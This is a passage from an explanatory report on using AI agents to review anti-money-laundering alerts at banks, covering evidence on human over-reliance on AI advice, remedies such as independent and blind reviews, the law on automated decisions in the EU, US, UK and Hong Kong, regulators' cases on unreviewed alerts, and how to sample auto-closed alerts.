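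Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI, so their results don't show how people would have done alone. Participants also encountered errors far more often than an analyst normally would, which may have kept them alert.

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Roos (2025) tested 163 people recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal networks. They made everyday choices, such as picking a house valuation or a job candidate, so they weren't acting as analysts either. Each was in one of five conditions: no AI, a recommendation without an explanation, one with a short explanation, one with a detailed explanation, or a strongly worded recommendation.

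The condition accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice. Differences at least that large would arise about one time in ten even if the condition had no effect. Trust was a better predictor, with each extra point on a seven-point scale associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in appropriate reliance. But participants rated the advice after reading it, so some may have called it trustworthy because they had already followed it.

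Roos also reports that a model including people's biases explains 84 percent of the variation in appropriate reliance. That figure is partly circular, because accepting a wrong recommendation counted as both automation bias and poor reliance.

### Following the advice one expected

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. People overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but followed it selectively when its advice matched ethnic stereotypes. Romeo and Conti describe one task in which participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. Participants were more willing to dismiss a low-scoring teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch teacher with a similar score.

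Working officials show the same pattern. Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers and found no general automation bias. The officers tended to accept recommendations that agreed with their own judgement and to doubt the rest. Romeo and Conti don't think such results disprove automation bias, because other experts have followed advice they claimed to distrust. For instance, radiologists in a study by Gaube and colleagues rated AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway.

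Selective trust is a particular danger in name screening. If an agent wrongly matches a customer to a man on a terrorism list, a reviewer may be slower to question the match when the customer's name or nationality fits a stereotype.

### How much a bad review can cost

Suppose an AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 alerts. A reviewer who works independently might catch 80 of the errors, while one who reads the AI's conclusion first might catch 40. These figures are invented, but doctors' accuracy dropped at least as steeply in an experiment by Bond and colleagues. Cardiology trainees read heart traces with 85 percent accuracy unaided and 42 percent when shown a wrong machine diagnosis. Other doctors' accuracy fell from 86 to 27 percent.

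| | No reviewer | Reads the AI's conclusion first | Works independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Errors left | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Agreement with the AI, if the reviewer overturns no correct answers | – | 96% | 92% |
| Correct answers the reviewer can overturn before the review adds more errors than it removes | – | 40 | 80 |

A bank that judged reviewers by how often they agreed with the AI would rank these two the wrong way round.

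Reviewers also overturn correct answers. If the reviewer who catches 40 of the AI's 100 errors also wrongly overturns 5 percent of its 900 correct answers, that adds 45 mistakes to the 60 left uncaught. The total is then 105, more than the 100 the bank would have had with no reviewer. But catching one missed launderer may be worth several needless escalations, so the bank should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

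### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The remedy with the best experimental support is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Romeo and Conti describe a test by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people chose substitutes for food ingredients. Some had to decide first, while others had to wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often under these methods than when they were given simple explanations. Agudo and colleagues found a similar effect when people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw a wrong AI assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it.

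Participants in the food experiment preferred the simple explanations, so analysts may skip the first step unless the software enforces it. Judging first can also cause problems. Cabitza and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer when the AI disagreed, or trusted the AI too much afterwards when it agreed. Showing the AI's answer first improved diagnostic accuracy but made wrong advice more influential.

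The main drawback of judging alerts before seeing the agent's conclusion is the time it takes. If an independent review took as long as a manual task at the Georgian bank, doing one for every alert would eliminate the saving of nearly 15 minutes. Doing it for one alert in ten would raise the average time from 13.8 to about 15.3 minutes, but would protect only those alerts. As a quicker compromise, the analyst could spend two minutes on the bank's own file and write a one-line provisional answer before the agent's conclusion appears. It is unclear whether two minutes would be enough.

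### Showing evidence without a verdict

A bank can also have the agent gather evidence but hide its recommendation, so the reviewer has no verdict to copy. Kupfer and colleagues tested a related idea with 93 people selecting job candidates. Those who saw a single overall score checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. Hiding the verdict makes reviews slower. It also doesn't prevent errors of omission, because the reviewer still won't see the appeal judgment if the agent never found it.

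Explanations are a more popular remedy, but the results are mostly disappointing. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve their decisions. People can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is sound, and complicated explanations are tiring to check. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's written analysis to an AI's predictions did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) reports on an agent that gave coherent reasons for departing from a fraud model's output, but those reasons led to misplaced confidence and did not reflect better judgement.

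Explanations can help when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with 731 people solving mazes. An analyst is therefore likely to find a link to the exact sentence in a court judgment more useful than three paragraphs of argument.

Telling analysts how accurate the AI is may also help. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which people who knew the AI's accuracy were better at telling when to follow it than people who saw heatmaps that highlight the parts of the input behind its answer. But few banks have a reliable accuracy figure to give their analysts, because they get so little feedback.

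### Planted cases and blind second reviews

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing whether people can recognise mistakes in AI advice. A bank could do this by taking an old case with known facts and changing one, for example by attributing a namesake's conviction to the customer or deleting the appeal judgment from the agent's summary.

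If an analyst reviews 100 alerts a week and two of them are planted, the bank has 50 results after about six months. If the analyst caught 30, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, and pooling the results for a whole team would show which kinds of error people miss.

The tests take up 2 percent of the analyst's time, and somebody has to write believable cases. The bank also needs to remove these cases before anyone contacts a real customer or files a report. Staff should know that the tests exist, and will probably resent them if managers use the results mainly for discipline.

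Planted cases give analysts some of the feedback they otherwise lack, but it isn't clear that feedback alone corrects over-reliance. Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 undergraduates feedback meant to match their trust to a system's actual performance, and it didn't help them reject bad recommendations. For now, the case for using planted errors to measure over-reliance is stronger than the case for using them to reduce it.

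In a blind second review, another analyst decides the same alert without seeing the agent's conclusion or the first analyst's decision. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestion. In the invented example, the reviewer who read the AI's conclusion first left 60 errors. A blind second reviewer who caught 80 percent of those would leave 12, while a second reviewer who also read the conclusion first and caught 40 percent would leave 36. In practice, both would probably miss more, because the errors a first reviewer misses tend to be the difficult ones.

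The argument for blind reviews rests more on this kind of reasoning than on trials with analysts. Blind reviews roughly double the labour, and someone has to settle the disagreements, so a bank might use them only for the most serious allegations and a small random share of other alerts.

### Lighter caseloads and training

The evidence is mixed on whether giving analysts more time helps. Cao and colleagues found that 40 participants relied more on the AI's suggestion when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted themselves more after a longer first look, though the effect varied with the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes earlier research on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous.

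Longer reviews are also expensive, since raising the average from 10 to 15 minutes requires 50% more analysts. It costs less to change the quota, for example by giving analysts credit for the extra time an escalation takes. Reminding people that they are responsible probably won't do much, since Kupfer and colleagues found that this had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked.

Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more when they knew the system could make mistakes, so training should include examples of the agent's errors. Knowledge of the subject also helps. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and doctors on wound assessment, and those with training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong AI advice. An analyst who understands how furniture importers pay their suppliers should likewise be better at spotting a wrong conclusion about an importer.

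General lessons about AI are less certain to help. In a study of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew a lot had the best-balanced trust, so a half-day course could conceivably leave staff overconfident.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. On easy tasks, the odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60 percent lower in the West Point group, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. The gap may reflect who goes to West Point rather than what they learn there. Training also takes analysts away from their alerts, and the bank has to repeat it when the agent changes.

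### Loss of skill

Junior analysts learn what normal business looks like by sorting through hundreds of dull alerts. If an agent does the sorting, they may move up to harder cases without that knowledge and be less able to catch the agent's mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, experience protected radiologists substantially, but only partly, against wrong AI suggestions. With those suggestions, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

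Direct evidence that analysts lose skill is thin. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people given fluent AI help had a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. Bagashvili's dissertation tested only immediate performance and found that experience did not predict accuracy with the tool. Bagashvili treats this as a benefit because the tool may help beginners perform like experts, but it could also mean that the experts weren't using what they knew.

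A bank can preserve its analysts' skills by having each of them handle some alerts without AI. Those alerts take longer, but the bank can also check the agent by comparing its answers with the analysts'.

### When a reviewer adds little

If reviewers catch few errors and overturn many good answers, letting the software decide alone may be better. The hypothetical reviewer who fixed 40 errors and added 45 cost the bank money and made its decisions worse. A weak review can also give managers false confidence that somebody has properly checked the alert. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyses one experiment in which an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from seeing the human recommendations.

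A bank can review only some of its alerts. If a review takes as long as a task at the Georgian bank, reading the AI's conclusion first on all 1,000 alerts would take about 230 hours and catch 40 errors. Independently reviewing a random 500 would take about 237 hours and also catch 40. If the bank could pick the 500 alerts where the AI was most likely to be wrong, it would catch more errors in the same time.

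Some fraud teams already divide the work this way. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes an online retailer's system in which analysts decide only the payments the model is uncertain about. But a bank learns of far fewer of its mistakes than a retailer does, so it needs other evidence, such as samples of closed alerts, before it can trust software to decide alone.

The bank should also find out why its reviewers add so little. An analyst who has two minutes per alert and a verdict already on the screen may catch almost no errors, but may do much better with more time and the evidence without the verdict.

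## What the law lets an institution leave to software

None of the main anti-money-laundering regimes requires a person to read every alert. They set stricter rules for decisions that exclude a customer, and they hold the institution responsible for anything its software misses.

### The European Union's new regulation

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, is the most explicit about what banks may automate. Article 76(5), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), lets them make decisions by automated processes, including AI, on three conditions. The software may process only data the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, the checks on who customers are and what they do. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention". The customer must also be able to get an explanation and challenge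 the decision, except where it concerns a suspicious activity report.

The decisions that need a person are those to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or reduce the due diligence on a customer. Closing an alert isn't on the list, but it can lead to something that is. In the invented furniture case, the rule would work like this:

| What the software does | Does Article 76(5) require human intervention? |
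|---|---|
| Closes the alert and changes nothing else | No |
| Closes the alert and moves the importer to lighter checks | Yes, for the lighter checks |
| Sends the alert to an analyst | No |
| Sends the alert to an analyst and starts stricter checks | Yes, for the stricter checks |
| Ends the bank's relationship with the importer | Yes |

Article 76 therefore protects customers from wrongful exclusion but does little to prevent missed cases. Article 69 partly fills this gap by requiring a bank to assess its customers' activity against "any relevant fact and information" that it knows or possesses (EUR-Lex). Reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough to require a report. The bank may therefore have broken the law if its file contains a document that contradicts the importer's story and the software closes the alert without using it. The bank's compliance officer must send the report, so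 reporting still involves a person.

The condition on data could be a problem for AI agents that search the web. Payment records should qualify, because Article 20 treats monitoring as part of due diligence. A newspaper article that an agent finds while investigating a suspicion less clearly qualifies, because the duty to assess suspicions is in another chapter. A bank could argue that the same search also keeps its knowledge of the customer up to date.

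The EU authority AMLA proposed further limits in June 2026. According to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, banks should let software close alerts only where automated analysis finds no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material sign of risk. Software normally raises an alert because something looks unusual, so this condition makes more sense if a second analysis, using more information, has to explain the anomaly. On that reading, software could close an alert on a large payment after matching it to an order the customer had announced, but closing it because of a low risk score with no explanation would be harder to defend.

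Under the draft, the bank would also have to test its monitoring regularly and be able to explain to the authorities what its tools do and produce. It would have to validate any material change to the monitoring logic and document the validation. CMS expected the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

The draft also asks banks to consider whether AI would improve their monitoring. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body whose members include PayPal and Revolut, asks AMLA in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) to confirm that a firm may consider AI and decide against it. It also complains that the draft doesn't define "materially", which could lead each country to apply a different standard. The same vagueness affects the rule on automatic closure, because a bank has to know which signs of risk are material before it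 can program software to look for them.

### Decisions that hurt the customer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. Closing an alert normally has no such effect on the customer, but blocking their salary or closing their only bank account clearly can.

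Having an employee sign off on the software's result doesn't always avoid Article 22. The software vendor Meelo's *Automated decisions in KYC* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision. The case concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders relied on heavily. So if a bank's staff close every account that scores above 0.95, the score may count as the decision even though an employee signs each closure.

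Meelo also reports that the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without real human intervention. Automated account closures at a bank raise the same question of whether a human really intervened.

### Whether monitoring software is "high-risk"

The EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements, including documentation, risk management and human oversight, on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These requirements do not cover most software that looks for criminals among a bank's customers.

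Annex III of the EU AI Act contains an exhaustive list of high-risk uses. The closest entry for banks, point 5(b), covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that this exception doesn't extend to anti-money-laundering systems. A system that looks for laundering and doesn't assess creditworthiness is still outside point 5(b), because the exception matters only for systems that the point would otherwise cover.

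A program that flags unusual payments could be classified as high-risk if the bank also uses its analysis to decide who gets a loan, for example by producing a credit score for a mortgage. Splitting the work between several AI agents wouldn't change the classification, because the Commission would assess the combined system. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't change it either, since it depends mainly on what the system is for.

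Annex III also covers some police uses of AI, but the Commission's draft excludes national financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive banks' reports, when they analyse information as an administrative task. It would be odd to treat a bank's monitoring as high-risk but not the agency's analysis of the resulting reports.

Even the final guidelines won't be binding, as the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

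Banks with a combined system have some time to prepare, because an EU amendment published on EUR-Lex has postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

### The United States

US rules mainly govern a bank's compliance programme as a whole. Section 1020.210 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires internal controls, independent testing, training and a person in charge of compliance. It doesn't specify who or what must review an alert. The manual that federal bank examiners use says management should be able to explain its monitoring criteria and thresholds. It also tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has an effective process for deciding whether to report suspicious activity, rather than on individual decisions. A US bank can therefore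 close alerts automatically, but it should be able to show why it chose those alerts and how it tests the results.

Banks used to follow 2011 guidance from the banking agencies when testing the statistical models behind such decisions, and a 2021 statement applied that guidance to anti-money-laundering systems. The agencies withdrew both documents on 17 April 2026. The replacement, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced to national banks, is shorter and more flexible.

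The new guidance covers only some of the software that handles alerts. A simple rule that flags several cash deposits below $10,000 isn't a "model" under the new definition, because it has no statistical theory behind it. A risk score from a model trained on old alerts is covered. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't apply to an agent that searches the web and recommends closing an alert. Banks therefore have the least specific guidance on the tools that are hardest to predict, although the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

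A bank still needs controls for an agent or other tool excluded from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but a footnote in the guidance leaves the choice of controls to the bank's own risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

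The agencies recommend that banks test covered models before first use and compare the models' output with what happened. This comparison is difficult for money laundering because banks get little feedback on their decisions.

FinCEN proposed a broader change in April 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) explains that the proposal distinguishes between establishing a compliance programme and maintaining it. If a bank has established a proper programme but runs it badly, supervisors could take significant action only over "significant or systemic" failures. Banking supervisors would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before acting. FinCEN wrote that it does not intend "regulatory second-guessing" of a bank's reasonable decisions about where to put its resources.

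A bank could use this proposal to defend closing alerts automatically. If it had good reasons to close its lowest-scoring alerts and spend the time on riskier customers, one missed launderer would be a weak basis for action against it. The proposal would protect the bank less if the software were faulty. A program that ignores payments from one country repeats the mistake in every such alert, which looks much more like a systemic failure than an analyst misreading one payment.

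### Britain, Hong Kong and the international standard

In Britain, regulation 28(11) of the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 requires "scrutiny of transactions" throughout a customer relationship, but it doesn't require a person to do it. The reporting offence described earlier applies to a bank's nominated officer, who never sees an alert that software closes. The officer is therefore unlikely to be personally liable for not reporting it, but the bank is still responsible for its monitoring.

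Britain has also rewritten its version of the GDPR rule, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may now generally make significant decisions about people automatically, with tighter limits for sensitive data. They must inform the person, listen to objections and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so British firms face much the same argument about what "meaningful" requires.

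The Hong Kong Monetary Authority encourages the use of AI. In September 2024 it asked banks to study whether AI could improve their monitoring and to submit their plans by the end of March 2025. Its general principles on AI, issued in 2019, make a bank's board and senior management accountable for the results. They also call for explainable systems, records that an auditor can follow, and supervision of vendors. A bank should therefore be able to reconstruct why its software closed an alert, but the principles don't require a person to read every alert.

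The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards, and its Recommendation 20 has much the same test for reporting as EU law. Like EU law, it leaves open how an institution reaches a suspicion, which is up to national law and the institution itself.

### What makes human intervention meaningful

Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful human intervention", and how much work a bank can save on decisions about customers will depend on what the term means. Under the least demanding interpretation, an employee only has to approve each decision. If the employee never rejects a recommendation, the software in practice makes the decisions. An employee who approves 600 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which is enough to read a conclusion but rarely enough to open a source.

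In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, European data-protection authorities say human review must be more than a "token gesture" and expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. For models, US agencies similarly recommend "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to bring about changes.

This approach can fail because a reviewer with the power to overrule software may still accept many of its errors, as participants did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. In a legal article on automated decisions, Levitina (2024) proposes regulating the reviewers as well as the software, with criteria for the reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character. Competence and knowledge should help, but it is harder to see how a supervisor would test moral character.

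A stricter interpretation requires the reviewer to look at the evidence again. The 2018 guidelines support this, because they call for the reviewer to consider all the relevant data. The wording of Article 76 supports it too, since the intervention has to "ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision, which a reviewer can't do by reading only its conclusion.

If a person had to redo every investigation, the cost would leave the permission to automate worth very little. A bank could reasonably make the review more thorough when a mistake would do more harm. Before closing the furniture importer's account, the reviewer should open the sources and confirm who they are about. If the recommendation is only to check the importer every two years instead of every year, the reviewer may just need to confirm the two or three facts it depends on.

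"Appropriateness" also means that a correct output may not justify the decision, so reviewers need to check more than whether the output is correct. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial Crime Compliance* describes a Slovenian bank that refused to open a basic account because the applicant was on a US sanctions list. The match was correct, but an advocate general, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, criticised the bank because nothing indicated that the account would break local anti-money-laundering rules or that closer checks on the applicant were impossible.

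The customer's right to an explanation offers a practical test of whether the reviewer's intervention was meaningful. If the reviewer can explain the decision only by repeating the software's score, it will be hard to argue that it was.

### When a vendor or parent company runs the system

Many institutions buy their monitoring from a vendor or use a system run by their parent company. Under Article 18 of the EU regulation, a bank may outsource many tasks if it first notifies its supervisor, but it remains "fully liable" for anything the provider does or fails to do. The bank must check the provider's work regularly and be able to show that it understands what the provider does and why.

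A bank can't outsource approving the criteria for detecting suspicious activity, deciding a customer's risk profile or deciding whether to accept a customer. A vendor may design a model and suggest a promotion threshold, but the bank itself has to approve the criteria. The bank can't outsource its reports either, except to another regulated company in the same group and the same member state. A German bank could therefore let its French parent run the software and review the alerts, but it would have to send its own reports.

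The bank remains legally responsible because it chose the customer, holds the customer's file and profits from the account. If a contract could transfer the duty, a bank could buy the cheapest monitoring available and blame the vendor for whatever it missed, and the supervisor might have no power over the vendor. A bank can still negotiate compensation from a vendor whose product fails, but that is a private matter between them.

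A bank will find it difficult to take responsibility for a model if the vendor keeps its methods secret. In its draft, AMLA expects banks to have "sufficient information" to question and explain a model, but doesn't require them to understand its full technical workings. The Electronic Money Association wants AMLA to confirm that a firm can meet this standard by understanding a tool's role, assumptions, limitations and performance, without seeing the source code or training data. The US guidance accepts that vendors may withhold code and data, but still recommends that banks learn about the data used to develop a model. This is a sensible minimum, because a bank in Cyprus, for example, needs to know if a vendor trained its model only on American customers, even if it never sees their records.

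Many institutions seem to manage their tools badly. In a July 2025 opinion cited by Mason Hayes & Curran, the European Banking Authority reported that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of compliance software, which it blamed on a lack of expertise and oversight. The figure shows that buying software doesn't by itself prevent such failures, but not that institutions with software fail more often, since most large institutions use it.

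An English court reached a similar conclusion in *Tonzip Maritime Ltd v 2Rivers Pte Ltd*. A shipowner refused to unload oil for a Russian company after a vendor's screening software linked the company to a person under sanctions. The contract let the shipowner refuse orders that exposed it to sanctions risk. The court found the refusal speculative, because there was no evidence that the person controlled the company in practice and the shipowner hadn't properly considered documents suggesting otherwise.

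## Testing the alerts that no person reviews

An institution is responsible for what its software misses, but its usual quality checks don't measure this. Senior reviewers normally re-read only alerts that an analyst closed, so they don't see those that software closed or that scored below the promotion threshold. In three recent US cases, regulators found that institutions had missed reportable activity this way.

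### The 20-point threshold at Merrill Lynch

In June 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the brokerage Merrill Lynch $7.5 million for failing to file SARs. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), Merrill relied on software run by its parent company, Bank of America. The software collected "events", which included automated alerts and referrals from employees, put related events into groups, and gave each group a risk score. A group became a case for investigation if its score reached 20, and nobody investigated the groups that stayed below that.

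A group's score could rise as new events arrived, but after 13 months in a group that had not become a case, an event "retired" without anyone investigating it. Suppose, for simplicity, that points add up, and a customer has a 12-point event in January 2021 and two 6-point events, in October 2021 and March 2022. The score reaches 18 in October, drops to 6 when the January event retires, and rises to 12 in March. The events total 24 points, but the score never reaches 20. The time limit keeps old events from piling up, but it also favours a launderer who moves money only once or twice a year.

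Merrill and Bank of America regularly tested the threshold. They sampled groups that scored below 20 and estimated the SAR yield, the share that would lead to a SAR if someone investigated them. From at least April 2020, some low-scoring groups had high estimated yields, sometimes higher than those of groups at or above 20. The companies didn't lower the threshold until December 2023.

Every threshold leaves some reportable activity unread, so a few missed cases wouldn't prove that the threshold was wrong. A higher yield below the threshold than above it is much stronger evidence, because it means the bank could have filed more reports without hiring anyone. If 3 percent of 1,000 investigated alerts lead to reports and 5 percent of 1,000 unread ones would have, investigating the unread ones instead would produce 20 more reports.

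The SEC says the activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars but doesn't give the yields or the number of missing reports. Its finding concerns certain groups, so it doesn't show that most low-scoring alerts were suspicious. Merrill settled without admitting the findings. But some of the unread events concerned customers who had already been the subjects of SARs, which an analyst would have seen in the firm's own records within minutes.

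The SEC concluded from the sampling results that Merrill knew, suspected or had reason to suspect that certain groups would lead to SARs. This could discourage testing, since a firm that never samples has no such results for a regulator to find. But regulators also penalise weak testing, as they did with a small New York bank.

### Automatic closure at Community Federal

Community Federal Savings Bank greatly expanded its payment processing, including cross-border payments, after 2020. On 21 May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and federal savings associations, announced an order against the bank, according to *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) by the law firm Willkie.

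The OCC's *Consent Order* finds that the bank hadn't adequately adjusted its monitoring rules and thresholds to the new business. The bank also used software to sort the resulting alerts, but deficiencies in the software's "logic, data, and methodology" led it to close alerts that it should have escalated. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The OCC adds that the software closed a very high percentage of all alerts. This is easy to misread as a very high percentage of wrong closures, which the order doesn't allege. The two can be far apart, as an invented comparison shows:

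| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Closed automatically | 95,000 | 60,000 |
| Share of closures that were wrong | 0.1% | 5% |
| Missed cases | 95 | 3,000 |

Bank A closes far more alerts, but Bank B misses about 30 times as many cases. Most alerts are harmless, so a high closure rate can be correct. At Community Federal, though, the OCC attributes the high rate to the software's deficiencies. A bank whose closure rate jumps should therefore find out why.

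The OCC doesn't describe the individual faults, but some are easy to imagine. The software might close every alert on a customer whom an analyst once cleared, which would be a fault of logic. If the country field arrived blank, the software might treat foreign payments as domestic. A model trained on alerts from before the expansion might have learned little that applies to the new customers. In each case, the software could work as designed and still close the wrong alerts.

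The bank's internal auditor missed the weaknesses in its anti-money-laundering programme and left high-risk areas out of the audit. The OCC cited this weak testing as one reason for its order, so avoiding tests does little to protect a bank.

### Bank of America's thresholds and late reports

On 13 October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion, the OCC $750 million and the sanctions office OFAC $11.6 million. According to MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures*, FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million against its own penalty. That leaves $450 million for FinCEN and a total of $1.2116 billion.

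In its settlement with FinCEN, Bank of America admitted the facts and violations, which date from January 2018 to July 2025. It failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). More than $1 billion of this involved national security and other priority risks, including Chinese money-laundering networks. The OCC found that the bank had not properly monitored trillions of dollars in transactions. Most of these were presumably lawful, so the figure isn't an estimate of laundered money.

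The OCC's December 2024 *Consent Order* against Bank of America describes a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for when alerts should lead to an investigation. It also finds that the bank had not devoted enough resources to investigations. These two failures can easily go together, because raising a threshold is a quick way to shrink a backlog. The OCC doesn't say that Bank of America chose its threshold for this reason, but a bank that does so is basing its definition of suspicious activity on its staffing budget.

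Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* reports two further Treasury findings. The bank left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for long periods, and it relied heavily on law enforcement inquiries and warnings from other institutions to identify suspicious activity. A bank that learns about a customer from the police can still file a good report, but by then the money has often gone.

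Bank of America replied that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and was "far along" with the required work, according to ABC News' *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026).

### How common such failures are

The Merrill and Bank of America cases concern the same group's monitoring programme, so they aren't independent examples. Regulators also publish orders only about failures they find and decide to pursue. The three orders can therefore show how leaving alerts unread leads to failures, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

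The European Banking Authority reported in July 2025 that more than half of serious compliance failures involved improper use of compliance software. This finding has a broader basis but similar limits. It comes from EuReCA, a database in which European supervisors record serious weaknesses they find in institutions' anti-money-laundering controls, so it describes recorded failures, not a random sample of institutions. The figure also doesn't show how many failures involved alerts that nobody read, because compliance software includes tools for checking identities and screening names.

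Each institution has to measure its own rate. The Law360 article *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that the Bank of America case has made compliance officers more worried about poor oversight of monitoring technology.

### How to sample the unread alerts

The bank starts by listing every alert that ended without a person reading it. The list should include alerts that stayed below the promotion threshold, alerts that closed automatically, events that expired, and matches that the software suppressed because an analyst had once cleared the customer. If the bank leaves out one of these groups, it will learn nothing about that group from the test.

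A computer then draws a random sample from the list. If managers chose the alerts, they might pick the most interesting or the easiest, which would not represent the rest.

Investigators examine each sampled alert as fully as they would a case. They read the customer's file, search company registers, court records and news in the relevant languages, and apply the legal test for reporting. A quick first-level review isn't enough, because it is likely to repeat the software's reasoning. Suppose software had closed the invented Tarn Street alert because the company was a genuine tile importer with four years of normal trade. A reviewer who saw only the bank's file might well agree, because the evidence against closure was in the British company register, which showed that the man behind the paying company also owned the supplier.

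It helps to mix in some alerts from above the threshold and hide all the scores. Otherwise reviewers will know that the software considered an alert harmless and may look less carefully. The mixture also lets the bank compare yields on both sides of the line using the same people and the same standard:

SAR yield = alerts that should lead to a SAR / alerts investigated

If investigators find 6 reportable alerts among 300 unread ones (a 2 percent yield) and 12 among 300 from above the threshold (4 percent), the score separates suspicious from harmless activity to some extent, but not all the unread alerts are harmless.

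Reviewers can also be too suspicious. If they wrongly call 1 in 100 harmless alerts reportable, a sample of 300 harmless alerts will produce about three apparent misses. A second investigator should check each apparent miss independently. The bank must then report the confirmed cases, in the United States usually within 30 days of detecting the facts.

Investigators reviewing an old alert should judge the software only on the evidence available when it closed the alert. If the software closed an alert in March and a newspaper exposed the customer in June, the investigators should record whether the evidence available in March justified escalation. They should record separately whether the bank should file a report now.

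### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a bank's software closed 500,000 alerts last year, and investigators examine a random 300 of them and find nothing to report. That sample is too small to show that the closures were safe.

If a share *p* of all the closures were wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* alerts contained no wrong closure would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1 percent, the chance that a sample of 300 alerts contains no errors is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. At higher error rates, the chance is even smaller. When a sample of 300 has no errors, statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit.

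One percent of 500,000 alerts is 5,000, which is an upper limit on the missed cases and not an estimate. The true number could be zero. But if the same bank investigated 100,000 other alerts and filed 4,000 SARs, it could have missed more cases than it reported, even though the sample was clean.

The calculation so far assumes that the investigators recognise every reportable case. If they recognise only 60 percent, the rate they observe is 0.6 × *p*. Dividing the upper limit by 0.6 to correct for this raises it from about 1 percent to about 1.7 percent, or 8,300 missed cases.

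| Sample with no misses found | Upper limit if reviewers catch everything | Missed cases in 500,000 | Upper limit if reviewers catch 60% | Missed cases in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
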